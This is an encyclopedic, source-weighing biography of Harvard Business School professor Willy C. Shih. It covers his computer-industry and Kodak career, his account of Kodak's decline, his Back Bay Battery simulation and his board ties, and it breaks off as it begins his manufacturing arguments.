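# Willy C. Shih: career from the electronics industry to Harvard Business School

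## Where did Willy Shih train, and what did he do in the computer industry?

Willy C. Shih is a professor at Harvard Business School who studies manufacturing, innovation and supply chains. From about 1979 to 1997 he worked for the American computer makers IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation and Silicon Graphics. He then held senior posts at the photographic company Eastman Kodak until 2005, and spent about a year at Thomson, a digital video firm based in Paris. He joined Harvard Business School in January 2007. He now holds the Cizik professorship of management practice, according to Harvard Magazine's *Five Questions with Willy Shih*. The school uses "management practice" for faculty it appoints mainly for their business experience.

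Shih trained in science, earning two bachelor's degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one in chemistry and one in life sciences, and a PhD in chemistry from the University of California, Berkeley. All three degrees are listed in the *Preliminary Proxy Statement* (2008) of Flextronics, a contract electronics manufacturer whose board he had just joined, and in *Willy C. Shih*, a page from Analysis Group, a consulting firm that offers him as an expert. None of his degrees is in economics, though he is sometimes described as an economist. The filings and biographies don't give the title or year of his dissertation.

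### Dating the career

Most of the evidence about Shih's posts comes from company filings and the short biographies that accompany his public appearances. The filings are much more reliable for dates, because a listed company must publish details of its officers and directors, does so at a known time, and answers to a regulator for mistakes. Kodak's annual report for 1998, prepared within two years of hiring him, gives the years he joined Digital and Silicon Graphics and the exact day he joined Kodak, 7 July 1997. The Flextronics filing covers 1997 to 2008 month by month. The filings disagree about his title at Kodak. The Flextronics filing lists him as a senior vice president for the whole period from July 1997, but Kodak still listed him as a vice president at the end of 1998.

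The biographies give more detail about what Shih did than about when he did it. Three of them come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US government body that holds hearings on trade and security with China. *Dr. Willy Shih* has no date, but the directorships it lists place it between 2008 and 2011. *Dr. Willy C. Shih*, which the commission used for a hearing in June 2011, repeats the account of his early career almost word for word. The third, also titled *Dr. Willy C. Shih*, is later and quite different. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so a sentence is no more credible because it appears in two of them.

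| Period | Employer or occupation | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1979 to about 1993 | IBM | Inference from totals in the biographies |
| 1994 to 1995 | Digital Equipment Corporation | Kodak |
| 1995 to July 1997 | Silicon Graphics | Kodak |
| July 1997 to February 2005 | Eastman Kodak | Kodak, Flextronics |
| February to August 2005 | Independent consultant on intellectual property | Flextronics |
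| August 2005 to September 2006 | Thomson | Flextronics |
| September 2006 to January 2007 | Independent consultant | Flextronics |
| From January 2007 | Harvard Business School | Flextronics |

The first row needs explaining because no filing covers it. According to the two earlier commission biographies, Shih spent 18 years in the computer industry, 14 of them at IBM. He left computing for Kodak in July 1997, and 18 years before that was 1979. Kodak recorded his age as 47 at the end of 1998, so he was 27 or 28 in 1979, a normal age for a chemist to finish a doctorate and take a first job. Shih himself also mentioned the 14 years at IBM in passing on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in the episode *How the U.S. Lost Chip Dominance and How It Can Be Regained* (2021).

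Subtracting 14 from 18 leaves four years for Digital and Silicon Graphics together. But if he joined Digital in 1994 and left Silicon Graphics in July 1997, the two jobs lasted between two and a half and three and a half years. Rounding explains the difference if he joined Digital in the first half of 1994. If he joined later, there was probably a short gap after IBM.

A different total, 28 years in industry, appears in nearly everything written about him since. The third commission biography credits all 28 to IBM, Digital, Silicon Graphics, Kodak and Thomson. But 18 years in computing, seven years and seven months at Kodak and 13 months at Thomson add up to 26 years and eight months. Even if the 18 was really eighteen and a half, the sum is only a little over 27. It reaches 28 only by adding the ten months Shih worked as an independent consultant and rounding up from 27 and a half. The figure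 is therefore best read as the time between his first job and Harvard. It also helps date the start of his career, since 28 years before January 2007 is again 1979.

### Three computer companies

Shih spent half of his industry career at IBM, the least documented part of it. The early biographies describe his work there as "mostly in product development", which means turning a technology into something the company can make and sell, but they name no product or location. The third biography lists fields he worked in over his whole career, including computer systems, semiconductors, software and scientific instruments. Scientific instruments would suit a chemist early in his career, but the list doesn't link any field to an employer.

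At Digital Equipment Corporation, Shih managed the engineering workstation business and the company's marketing for the Windows NT and UNIX operating systems. Workstations were powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists, and Digital built them around its own Alpha processor. In a February 1992 press release, *Digital Announces the Alpha Open Computing Architecture, the World's Fastest Microprocessor*, the company presented Alpha as the fastest RISC chip in the world. A RISC (reduced instruction set computing) processor gains its speed by using only a small set of simple instructions, which it carries out very quickly.

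The two operating systems belong with the workstations because an Alpha machine could run either. Engineers were used to UNIX. Windows NT was Microsoft's new system for business and technical users, and it also ran on Intel processors, so a customer who chose it could more easily buy the next computer from another company. Selling both must have been complicated. The year before Shih arrived, the masthead of a staff newsletter, Digital Equipment Corporation's *Forefront* (1993), listed a Windows NT programme and a UNIX marketing group separately, each with a different person's name. If Shih ran the marketing of both, Digital had probably brought them closer together by then, though no document from his time there confirms this.

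He stayed about a year, perhaps less, before moving to Silicon Graphics. The company specialised in what it called visual computing, meaning machines fast enough to draw and move three-dimensional images. In a summary of its new products, Silicon Graphics (1994) described a range from the Indy, a desktop machine, to the much more powerful Onyx, which was then gaining processor technology like that in supercomputers. According to the commission's early biographies, Shih led marketing for the Advanced Systems Division, which covered high-performance computers and advanced graphics systems. That description fits the Onyx much better than the Indy.

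Kodak's filing gives him a different title, vice president of marketing for technical computing. The two titles may well describe the same job, since high-performance computers sold largely to scientists and engineers, or he may have held one post after the other in his two years at Silicon Graphics. Kodak's version is the better source for his formal title because Kodak recorded it soon after he left Silicon Graphics.

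### The alliance with Apple and Motorola

The biggest claim about Shih's time at IBM, that he was "an architect" of its collaboration with Apple and Motorola in the early 1990s, appears only in the third commission biography. Apple and IBM had been rivals in personal computers for a decade when they signed a letter of intent in July 1991. They completed the agreements on 2 October.

All three firms were worried about Intel, whose processors ran most personal computers, and two of them were also worried about Microsoft. Apple had the most pressing technical problem. Its Macintosh computers used Motorola's 68000 family of chips, which were falling behind Intel's, according to the Computer History Museum's *Transplanting the Mac's Central Processor*. IBM had a fast RISC design, called POWER, in its own workstations. It had also fallen out with Microsoft in 1990 and, according to Elmer-DeWitt's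 *Apple and IBM* (2014), found in Apple a partner that feared the combination of Windows and Intel as much as it did. Apple and IBM were Motorola's best customers, according to *Russell Stanphill*, Texas Monthly's profile of the man who headed the new chip's development team. A joint processor would let Motorola keep supplying Apple and give it a chip to sell to everyone else.

Apple and IBM set out the plan's five parts in *Apple, IBM Finalize Milestone Technology Alliance* (1991). The companies would make Macintoshes work better on IBM networks and develop a family of RISC chips, the PowerPC, along with a common software environment to run on it. Two joint ventures would work on multimedia and on a new operating system built from reusable blocks of code called objects.

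A second release of the same day, Apple, IBM and Motorola's *Apple, IBM to Use PowerPC Microprocessors in New Low-Cost RISC Systems* (1991), describes how the work on the chip was divided. IBM contributed the POWER design and licensed one of its manufacturing processes to Motorola. More than 300 engineers from IBM and Motorola would work together at a design centre in Austin, Texas, while staying on their own firms' payrolls. IBM would make chips for its own machines, and Motorola would supply Apple and sell to other manufacturers.

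PowerPC arrived within the two to three years the companies had promised, and Apple sold its first PowerPC Macintoshes in 1994. Apple wrote an emulator, software that translated instructions meant for the 68000 chips, so that old programs would still run, though more slowly. But the chip never became the rival to Intel that its makers had wanted. Outside the Macintosh, it was used mainly in video games and embedded systems (computers built into other equipment), and Apple switched to Intel in 2006. Taligent, the operating-system venture, did worse. Apple had lost interest in it by 1995, and IBM closed it a few years later. IBM also went back to Intel-based systems, according to EBSCO's summary of the alliance.

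There is no independent evidence of Shih's part in this deal. Neither press release of October 1991 names him. The encyclopedia article *AIM alliance* credits Phil Hester, a designer of IBM's workstations, with persuading IBM's president, Jack Kuehler, that the company needed such a partnership, and Kuehler with calling Apple. Shih's absence from the releases proves little, since companies quote their presidents and leave out the managers who did the work. Many people worked on this deal; Stanphill recalled as many as a hundred lawyers at a time during three months of negotiation.

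If the dates above are right, Shih was at IBM in 1991. He told Odd Lots that he had once lived in Austin, but not when or for which employer. This is compatible with a real role in the alliance, and "an architect" allows for many others. Still, the claim does not appear in the commission's two earlier biographies, and it rests on a text written about twenty years after the event. It is safest to treat it as Shih's own account until a document from the time turns up.

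George Fisher, who welcomed the alliance's agreements in 1991 as chairman of Motorola, was running Kodak by the time Shih went there in 1997. Whether the two had met through PowerPC is unknown.

### From products to factories

Shih is now best known for his views on manufacturing, but he started on the product side at IBM, as he told Wang in 2017 in *5 Questions with a Professor*, an interview for the business school's student newspaper. As he moved into general management, his job came to include more and more factories. "So you might say I backed into it", he said. After seeing how much a good manufacturing operation could do for a business, he set about learning how to run one.

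That fits the dated record quite well. Shih spent most of his time at IBM on product development, and much of what the biographies describe at Digital and Silicon Graphics was marketing. In ITIF's *Global Supply Chains Under Pressure, With Willy Shih* (2020), a podcast from a Washington think tank, he said that factories around the world had reported to him. The third commission biography lists five countries: the United States, China, Ireland, Japan and Mexico. Neither source links the factories to a particular employer. But Kodak's annual report for 1998 shows that the company had plants in all five countries, and Kodak had hired him in July 1997 as chief operating officer of its digital imaging division, according to Laser Focus World's *Mary Jane Hellyar to lead Kodak Display and Components Group*. He may have managed some manufacturing before then, most likely in Digital's workstation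 business, but most of it was probably at Kodak.

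## What did he run at Kodak and Thomson, and how does he explain Kodak's decline?

Shih spent most of his time at Kodak running its digital camera business. He joined as chief operating officer of Digital and Applied Imaging, the division that sold digital cameras and related products, and became the division's president a month later, according to Laser Focus World. Kodak had set up the division in 1994, before he arrived, according to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of the company's long search for new businesses.

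By 2003 the division sold EasyShare cameras, inkjet paper and the online photo services of Ofoto, a subsidiary. That January Kodak gave Shih a new chief operating officer from its finance department. Shih said in Kodak's release that the appointment would put more operational talent into "accelerating profitable growth". Kodak then hired Yusuke Kojima, the founding head of Olympus's digital imaging division, to run the camera line under Shih from Yokohama. Imaging Resource's *Two coups for Kodak as new appointments announced* (2003) covered the arrivals of Kojima and Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive who became Kodak's president and Shih's new boss.

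On 21 August 2003 Kodak reorganised its businesses and named Shih president of Display and Components, which made image sensors and was developing a new kind of display. He continued to run the camera division on an interim basis, according to Kodak's August 2003 release. Less than four months later, on 10 December, Kodak called him the camera division's former president and put Gregory Westbrook, one of Shih's managers, in charge of cameras in a new organisation that combined digital products with film, according to its December 2003 release.

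Laser Focus World reported Shih's resignation on 22 November 2004. He expected to leave in January 2005 and then consult for Kodak on certain projects. According to the dates in the Flextronics filing, he left in February. Kodak was probably one of his clients during the six months of independent consulting that followed.

Later biographies merge these posts. An early one from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists him as president of Kodak's consumer digital unit "from 1997 until early 2005". He did leave Kodak in early 2005, but his camera job had ended more than a year earlier. The biographical note to an article he published in 2016 lists him as a senior vice president from 1997 to 2003, which matches his time in the camera job but omits his last year at Kodak.

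### Sales, market share and profit

The same commission biography says Shih took the business to its "first $1 B in revenue". In August 2003, Kodak gave a slightly lower figure, saying he had built "nearly a $1 billion operation" in five years. Both can be true if sales passed $1 billion in his last months there, but neither source gives yearly sales.

The market-share figures are less flattering, at least for the middle of his time.

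| Year | Kodak's share of US digital cameras | Sony's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 27% | 31% |
| 2002 | 13% | 24% |
| 2003 | 17.9% | 21.7% |
| 2004 | 21.9% | 19.4% |
| 2005 | 24.9% | 16.9% |

All of these numbers except Kodak's 27% in 1999 come from the market research firm IDC. *Kodak beats its competitors in the digital camera derby* (Deseret News, 2005) reports the figures up to 2004, and *Kodak increases US market share* (Tomkins, 2006) reports those for 2005. The 1999 figure comes from Forrester's *TIER*, an article on the company's business model. Forrester also puts Kodak at 15% in 2003, almost three points below IDC, so the 1999 figure may not be strictly comparable. But a difference in method is unlikely to explain a fall from 27% to 13%, so Kodak seems to have lost about half its share during Shih's first five years in the job.

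Kodak then recovered quickly. It had launched the cheap, easy-to-use EasyShare line in 2001, and its share was already rising in 2003. In 2004 it overtook Sony to lead the US market, shipping 4.88 million cameras there, 66% more than the year before. Worldwide, it came third that year with an 11.8% share, behind Canon and Sony, according to Digital Trends' *Canon leads in digital camera sales*. Westbrook was running the camera business by then, though the product line and much of the management dated from Shih's time.

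Vinokurova and Kapoor found that Kodak's digital photography business did not break even until 2003, and Deseret News reported that its digital cameras first made a profit in 2004. So the business lost money for nearly all the time Shih ran it. Vinokurova and Kapoor attributed the losses first to slow demand and then, once people wanted digital cameras, to a price war among the many firms selling them. Kodak expected most of the money to come from paper, ink and other printing supplies.

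### Patents and the case against Sun

Shih also "initiated and managed" Kodak's patent licensing programme for digital still cameras, according to a later biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In such a programme, a company works out which products use its patents and asks their makers to pay for a licence, with a lawsuit as the usual alternative.

Kodak had many inventions to license. One of its engineers, Steve Sasson, built a prototype of the first portable digital camera in 1975, and the company built the first megapixel image sensor in 1986. The biography doesn't give the licensing programme's start date or its earnings under Shih, but from 2008 to the middle of 2011 Kodak took in almost $2 billion from licences and patent disputes. Its dispute with Apple and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, centred on a way of previewing pictures that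 Kodak had patented in 2001, while Shih ran the camera business.

Shih's part in Kodak's lawsuit against Sun Microsystems is better documented. In 1995 Sun had introduced Java, a programming language whose programs run on many kinds of computer. Kodak sued in 2002 over patents it had acquired in 1997 when it bought Wang Laboratories' imaging software business. The patents described how one program can "ask for help" from another, and Kodak argued that Java worked in a similar way. Sun denied this and said the patents were invalid.

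On 1 October 2004, after a three-week trial, a federal jury in Rochester, Kodak's home town, found that Sun had infringed three Kodak patents. Kodak planned to ask for $1.06 billion, half the operating profit Sun had made over three and a half years from servers and storage equipment that ran Java. The companies settled the night before the hearing on damages. Sun paid $92 million and admitted nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Settles Kodak's Java Lawsuit for $92 Million*. In return, it received a licence for Java under all Kodak's patents.

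The verdict worried many people in the software industry. Critics said the patents covered techniques that were not new, according to ADTmag's *Sun's Kodak moment* (2004). The magazine added that Kodak had sold the Wang business two years after buying it but claimed to have kept the patent rights. Shih, who spoke for Kodak on the settlement, nonetheless called the patents "fundamental Kodak patents" in *Kodak, Sun Settle for $92 M* (2004).

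According to the later commission biography, Shih led the negotiations with Sun. His statement doesn't prove that, but it makes the claim much more credible than the one about his role in IBM's alliance with Apple. When he made it, he was in charge of displays and sensors, which had nothing to do with Java, so Kodak had little reason to quote him unless he had worked on the case.

### Two claims about displays and sensors

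A speaker biography from NAW, an American association of wholesalers, says Shih ran "the world's first OLED production line". An OLED, or organic light-emitting diode, gives off light from thin organic layers, so a screen made of them needs no backlight. Kodak researchers published the first paper on efficient OLEDs in 1987. But Pioneer, a Japanese electronics firm, was selling an OLED display for cars by 1996, according to Ghosh and Van Slyke in *OLEDs*. Van Slyke worked for Kodak, so he had no motive to play down its part.

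Kodak made a narrower claim at the time. In December 2001 it formed a joint venture with Sanyo, SK Display, to build the first full-scale factory dedicated to full-colour, active-matrix OLED displays, as Compound Semiconductor reported in *Kodak, Sanyo Form Joint Venture to Manufacture OLED Displays*. In an active-matrix display, transistors behind the screen control each point of light separately, which suits detailed moving pictures. SK Display's screen went into a Kodak camera, the EasyShare LS633, in 2003. Ghosh and Van Slyke call this the first product with a full-colour active-matrix OLED screen that people look at directly. (Another firm had already sold tiny ones for viewing through a lens.)

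"Running" also overstates his role if the biography means this factory. It was in Japan, and Sanyo owned 66% of the venture and Kodak 34%, according to *Kodak, Sanyo form Joint Venture to Manufacture OLED Displays*. The partners had planned full production for early 2003, and Shih took over Kodak's display business that August. The venture never became a major producer, and Sanyo agreed to buy Kodak's stake and close the venture, according to CDRinfo.

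The other claim, that he managed a chip plant whose devices worked on the surface of Mars, is better supported. Display and Components made charge-coupled devices, chips that turn light into an electrical signal, and two Mars rovers have carried Kodak's. Sojourner used them in 1997, according to Quality Magazine's *Kodak imaging technology explores Mars*, six years before Shih took charge of the sensor business. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has four science cameras that use a sensor called the KAI-2020. Tech Briefs' *Image sensors enable Curiosity to capture high-definition images from Mars* attributes the sensor to Truesense Imaging, a Rochester company that had taken over the line, while Wallace (2011), in *Kodak CCD image sensor to launch as part of Jupiter-exploring Juno spacecraft*, still calls it a Kodak product. The claim is therefore true of the business he managed, but it is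 unknown whether the factory made Curiosity's chips during his year and a half there.

### Why Shih thinks Kodak declined

Shih (2016) argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* that Kodak's senior managers tracked how fast digital photography was replacing film and knew what was coming. By his account, they struggled because digital photography could not earn what film had, and because the film business was very hard to shrink. He rejects the story that has become standard since Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, that the company invented a technology and then failed to see what it would do.

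He starts with how difficult it was to make colour film. Kodak coated rolls of plastic 60 inches wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each of a precise thickness, while the plastic moved at 300 feet a minute. Workers had to splice in new rolls without stopping the line, then cut and package the film, all in the dark. Kodak's profits depended on this difficulty, since only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could make film well enough, and on a large enough scale, to compete seriously.

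Digital cameras had no such protection. They used semiconductors, which other companies were already making in huge volumes for computers and communications, and suppliers sold the parts to anyone who would pay. The parts were also modular, with standard connections, so a good engineer could buy a full set and put together a camera without understanding how every part worked. Kodak invented the colour filter found on virtually every colour image sensor, but Shih thinks it had little hope of competing as a volume supplier of sensors. Even Sony and Panasonic, which knew electronics far better than Kodak, lost much of their advantage as televisions and other products also came to be built from modular parts that anyone could buy.

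As film sales fell, each roll cost more to make, because a film factory has large fixed costs. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film dropped below a single production batch. Kodak couldn't make a large batch and store it, because film expires. Shorter runs would have wasted time and materials on setup, and smaller machines would have meant new investment in a declining product. Dropping the film would have pushed its remaining users, especially professionals, towards digital. For a while, cinema film absorbed much of the factories' overhead, but then cinemas went digital too.

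Kodak also lost the support of shops. A customer with a film camera visited three times, to buy film, drop it off and collect the prints, and many retailers made more from developing and printing than from almost anything else they sold. As that trade shrank, they had less reason to stay loyal to Kodak. Shih does blame management for not fully recognising how badly digital photography would hurt printing. The mistake was costly because Kodak was counting heavily on paper and ink. It later spent heavily on inkjet printers, without success.

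### How well the explanation holds up

Shih took part in this history, as he says in the article. His account is most useful on the economics of film and cameras, where other evidence supports it. Vinokurova and Kapoor, who worked from company records and analysts' reports, also reject the idea that Kodak failed through inertia alone. They describe the same price competition and low barriers to entry, and they also point to the smartphone, which replaced the camera and let people share pictures without printing them.

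Shih is less convincing on how Kodak organised itself. He calls the charge that it held back digital products to protect film "overblown". He points to his own division, which had no old factories or habits to defend and built "a leading market share position". But in the IDC figures, Kodak first led the American market in 2004, the year after it merged that division with film.

In the reader comments under the MIT Sloan Management Review article, former employees disagree about the charge itself. Craig McGowan, a product manager in Shih's unit, saw no lack of commitment to digital. Stephen Waybright, an engineer at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, recalled a strategy of growing digital only where it would not reduce film sales. He wrote that by 1993 his team could have opened its remote printing centre to people with home computers. Both may well be right, since Waybright left the year Shih arrived.

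Shih's replies to readers show that the conflict had not ended by then. He recalled that the film side of the company had bought a start-up called PictureVision and given it exclusive rights to online photo printing, which worked against what his division was trying to do. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that his division was free of the old business.

Other critics place the fatal mistakes earlier. Kodak sold its drug business and spun off its chemical company in 1994. *Cutting and pasting about Kodak's demise* (2016), a blog post replying to Shih, blames managers for shedding businesses that produced cash and for cutting research. Kodak's health division, which included the drug business, earned about a quarter of the company's profits in 1991. But Kodak had borrowed heavily to buy most of the drug business for $5.1 billion in 1988. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993,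 told Vinokurova and Kapoor that only film generated significant cash, and not enough to fund the other businesses. The criticism about research is weaker still, because Kodak spent more than 5% of its revenue on research over the four decades to 2006.

Kodak's drug business also complicates Shih's suggestion that the company might have done better by applying its skill in chemistry and coating to other products, as Fuji did. The business was an attempt to do that, starting from a library of 500,000 compounds left over from film research, but Kodak could not afford to wait for it to become profitable.

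The most popular rival explanation comes from Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a book about good companies that fail because they keep listening to their existing customers while a new technology overtakes them. *What Should Kodak Have Done?* presents Kodak as a classic case. But Kodak tried Christensen's usual remedy, a separate division for the new technology, and that division still couldn't replace film's profits.

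Shih concedes that leaving film early would have meant giving up a great consumer business, and he says managers don't learn to do that at business school. Charles Green, another reader, objected that Intel had done something very similar in 1985, when it abandoned the memory chips it was known for, and that its chief executive had written a well-known book about it. The comparison is only partly fair, because Intel had microprocessors to turn to, while Kodak's digital business was losing money until 2003.

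### Camera manufacturing and Thomson

In August 2006 Kodak agreed to outsource manufacturing of its consumer digital cameras to Flextronics, whose board Shih later joined. About 550 employees were to move with the work, which also included testing, logistics and some design, according to SMT007 Magazine's *Flextronics Signs Deal with Kodak* (2006). Kodak kept its patents and research. The deal fits Shih's account that a competent firm could assemble a digital camera from standard parts, but he had left Kodak a year and a half earlier, and no source connects him with the deal.

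By then he was an executive vice president at Thomson and co-head of its Technology Group. He was responsible for corporate research, patents and licensing, and two smaller businesses that the early commission biography does not name. The job drew more on his patent work at Kodak than on his years selling cameras. Neither the biography nor the Flextronics filing explains why he left after 13 months or describes any results.

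## What post has he held at Harvard Business School, and what does he teach?

Shih joined Harvard Business School in January 2007 as a senior lecturer and became a professor of management practice within four years. He later received the Robert and Jane Cizik professorship. He belongs to the school's Technology and Operations Management unit and teaches MBA students and executives.

### From senior lecturer to professor

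Flextronics still described Shih as a senior lecturer in July 2008. An online copy of his biography dated 27 September 2010 gives his title as professor of management practice, so he was probably promoted between those dates. The copy comes from an obscure website, but its wording closely matches the biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used in June 2011.

The named chair is harder to date. *Q&A with Willy C. Shih* (2012), in Harvard Magazine's September-October issue, gives his professor's title without the chair. The commission's later biography includes the chair and describes a book he published in 2012 as recent, so he probably received the chair within a few years of the book. He may have had it earlier, though, since magazines sometimes shorten titles.

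His title may have changed again since. In April 2025 ASI, a trade publisher for the promotional-products industry, called him the "Robert and Jane Cizik Baker Foundation Professor" in *Counselor Top 40 Supplier Gemline Hosts Tariffs Webinar With Supply Chain Expert*. Harvard Business School's *Entrepreneurial Management* lists Lynda Applegate as a Baker Foundation Professor who holds her earlier chair as emerita, so the title may go to professors who have formally retired but still work at the school. That would fit Shih, who was 73 or 74 then. But Analysis Group still gives the older title, the Cizik chair, which is safer to use without confirmation from Harvard.

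The school expects a professor of management practice to turn business experience into teaching and writing, whereas a research professor normally earns the post by publishing peer-reviewed studies. The unit's awards reflect this difference. Harvard Business School's *Technology & Operations Management* lists dozens of prizes from scholarly societies for Shih's colleagues, many of them for technical papers, and two awards for Shih. He shared one with his colleague Gary Pisano for the best article of 2009 in Harvard Business Review, a magazine for managers. The other, the Greenhill Award of 2020, recognises service to the school.

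Shih's research questions tend to come from his old jobs. He told Harvard Magazine that he had "confronted a lot of puzzles" in industry and had been looking at them since he arrived at Harvard. One puzzle came from Kodak's attempt to make digital cameras in Rochester.

### Courses and cases

The unit studies how organisations design, run and improve the processes that produce their goods and services. According to Harvard Business School, it used to concentrate on factories and physical products, and has since added information technology, supply chains and service industries. Shih's subjects are mostly factories, physical products and supply chains.

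He has taught Technology and Operations Management, a required first-year MBA course, since at least 2010. Wang still introduced him in 2017 as a "beloved professor" of the course. He has also taught a second-year elective, Building and Sustaining a Successful Enterprise, and classes in the school's executive education programmes.

He teaches some of his classes in Asia. In January 2017 he led a second-year field class in China, and he told Wang that the people he met there gave him more chances to learn. Three years later he took students to Shenzhen, Hong Kong, Myanmar and Sri Lanka to study the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build infrastructure and trade links abroad. Vail Symposium's *Professor of Management Practice in Business Administration* describes that trip as one of several MBA classes he has taken to China.

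Business teachers in Cambridge and Boston rely heavily on cases, which describe a company's situation, usually up to the point where a manager has to make a decision. Students read the case before class, work out what they would do, and defend their answer in class as the teacher asks questions. By the time of the commission's later biography, Shih had written or co-written more than 125 cases and other teaching materials, on industries from semiconductors and consumer electronics to aerospace.

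### Back Bay Battery

Shih's best-known teaching material is Back Bay Battery, an online simulation in which students read a short case about an invented company and then run it. *Back Bay Battery, Inc* (Shih and Christensen, 2008) describes the original problem facing the company, which makes nickel-metal hydride (NiMH) rechargeable batteries and has already missed one change of technology. It didn't invest in lithium-ion batteries in time because its own business was sound when they appeared and falling prices kept its research budget small. By 2008 it is too far behind to enter the lithium market. It survives by selling to makers of power tools, two-way radios and portable power packs, which need tough batteries that can deliver a lot of current.

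Another technology, the ultracapacitor, is now arriving. A battery stores energy through chemical reactions, while a capacitor holds electric charge on two electrodes, so it charges much faster and wears out more slowly. The energy it stores is ½CV², where C is its capacitance (charge held per volt) and V is the voltage. Doubling the capacitance doubles the energy, but this is hard to do without making the device too big. NASA built a demonstration drill that charged in one minute, compared with two to four hours for a typical NiMH battery. The drill then ran for three minutes, long enough to drive about 30 screws.

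The manager has to decide how to spend a research budget of only 2-3% of revenue. One of Back Bay's largest customers, a tool maker, wants cheaper and more powerful NiMH batteries and has been looking at Chinese suppliers. Meeting this request would take nearly the whole budget. An ultracapacitor project could cost $1 million to $7 million a year for four to seven years or more, and the result might not suit the company's current customers. The manager's own job is also at risk, since the previous manager lost his after overestimating sales and overspending on research.

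Students in the simulation face this decision repeatedly over eight simulated years, according to Stanford's course page *Strategic Innovation Simulation*. In a classroom discussion, they would argue about it once. They divide research money between the existing batteries and the new technology, choose which markets to pursue on incomplete information, and must meet financial targets. Stanford's students play once alone and then up to three times in teams of three, and submit the score from their final run.

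A 2019 version of the reading replaces NiMH with a sealed type of lead-acid battery and calls the new devices supercapacitors. The customers are now makers of cars, automated warehouse equipment and backup power systems. Harvard Business Publishing's *Strategic Innovation Simulation* offers players five kinds of research project for each technology, with these estimated total costs:

| Aim of the project | Lead-acid battery | Supercapacitor |
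|---|---|---|
| Store more energy | $12-54 million | $20-70 million |
| Survive more recharges | $5-48 million | $10-72 million |
| Lose charge more slowly | $10-32 million | $10-64 million |
| Recharge faster | $4-35 million | $5-42 million |
| Cut production costs | $4-42 million | $15-49 million |

Even at the lowest estimates, all five supercapacitor projects would cost $60 million, compared with $35 million for the lead-acid ones. Each would also take at least five years, so a player would need to start by the fourth year to finish within the eight-year game. These numbers are meant only for the game. The reading lists possible energy gains of up to 5,200 watt-hours per kilogram for lead-acid batteries, which is far beyond any real battery, and includes a warning that it isn't a source of primary data.

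The simulation teaches Christensen's theory by putting students under the pressures the theory describes, from their best customers and from this year's profit target. Investing early is also risky, because the money can run out before the new product finds enough buyers. Students at Stanford read about the innovator's dilemma before they play and are asked afterwards what they found hardest about dividing the research money.

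The game is a lot like Shih's account of Kodak, since players see the new technology coming and struggle to pay for the change. But the profits differ. In the 2008 reading, players can charge more for better ultracapacitors, which gives them a way to pay for the change that Kodak, by Shih's account, probably didn't have.

### Directorships and expert work

Shih joined the board of Flextronics, the company Kodak had chosen to make its cameras, on 10 January 2008, a year after he started at Harvard. Michael Marks left the board at the same time, according to Evertiq's *Flextronics appoints Harvard senior lecturer*. Shih's departure date is not established, but the commission's later biography still lists him as a director, so he probably stayed until at least late 2012.

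By July 2008 he was also a director of Atheros Communications, a California company that designed chips for wireless networks. His June 2011 biography no longer mentions the directorship.

His third company was QD Vision, a Massachusetts firm that developed quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that can improve the colours on a screen. The commission's undated biography lists him as its non-executive chairman, the June 2011 biography as chair of its technical advisory board, and the later one as a member of its board of directors. The undated biography is probably the earliest, because it still includes Atheros. He may have moved from one role to the next, or held some of them at the same time.

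Two consulting firms, Analysis Group and Keystone, also list him as an expert. Such firms supply specialists to companies and their lawyers, often for court cases. Analysis Group gives his interests as intellectual property, manufacturing and supply chains, which fits his experience managing patent disputes at Kodak. Neither firm gives dates or clients, so the listings show that he was available for this work but not how much he did.

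### What the business ties mean for readers

Flextronics bought parts from Atheros while Shih was a director of both companies. In 2008, Flextronics disclosed that these purchases made up about 6.9% of Atheros's revenue in its most recent financial year. Most of the other Flextronics directors' business links fell below 2%, but another director was linked to a supplier that got 9.2% of its revenue from Flextronics.

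The Flextronics board nonetheless judged Shih independent under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares traded. The test is whether a relationship would interfere with a director's judgment in doing the job. The board noted that the purchases were part of ordinary business and that Shih had no management role at Atheros. He also sat on none of the board's three standing committees at the time. The board's decision seems reasonable, but it concerned his duties as a director and doesn't settle whether his writing on manufacturing is free of outside interests.

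The ties don't all push his work in one direction. Flextronics depended on companies outsourcing their manufacturing, and Shih became known for warning that such outsourcing could harm the United States. His doubts about bringing factories back to America fit more easily with the interests of a manufacturer with plants abroad. In the 2025 webinar that ASI reported, he said a new American factory could take ten years to see its first return. That may well be right, and he may have left the Flextronics board long before, but the claim is worth checking against independent figures.

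His directorships also gave him a close view of the industries he writes about, which is part of what a professor of management practice is expected to offer. The commission's biographies named the companies, so people following its hearings could take those ties into account. His expert work is harder to assess in this way because the clients are usually known only when a case becomes public. Shih told Wang that he avoids aligning himself with a political party because he wants people to see him as "an honest and trusted source of expertise". Staying out of party politics helps with that, but readers of his work on contract manufacturing or chips have more reason to ask about his commercial ties than his political ones.

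## What has he argued about manufacturing, and what influence has it had?

Shih argues that a country that stops making advanced products gradually loses the ability to invent new ones. He and Gary Pisano made this case in their award-winning Harvard Business Review article, *Restoring American Competitiveness* (Pisano and Shih, 2009), and developed it in a book, *Producing Prosperity* (Pisano and Shih, 2012). Shih told a trade publication that the book's main purpose was to "elevate the discussion" about manufacturing (Poulson, 2012). In recent interviews he has talked more about why production is so hard to bring back once it has left.

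### The industrial commons

Pisano and Shih use "industrial commons" for the skills, know-how and suppliers that companies in a region share. The term refers to the common land where everyone in a community could once graze their animals. No single company owns these resources, but all of them benefit from having them nearby. For example, makers of chips, disk drives, solar panels and displays all need people skilled in thin-film deposition, which is coating a surface with extremely thin layers of material. A region that is good at making one of these products therefore has a head start in the others.

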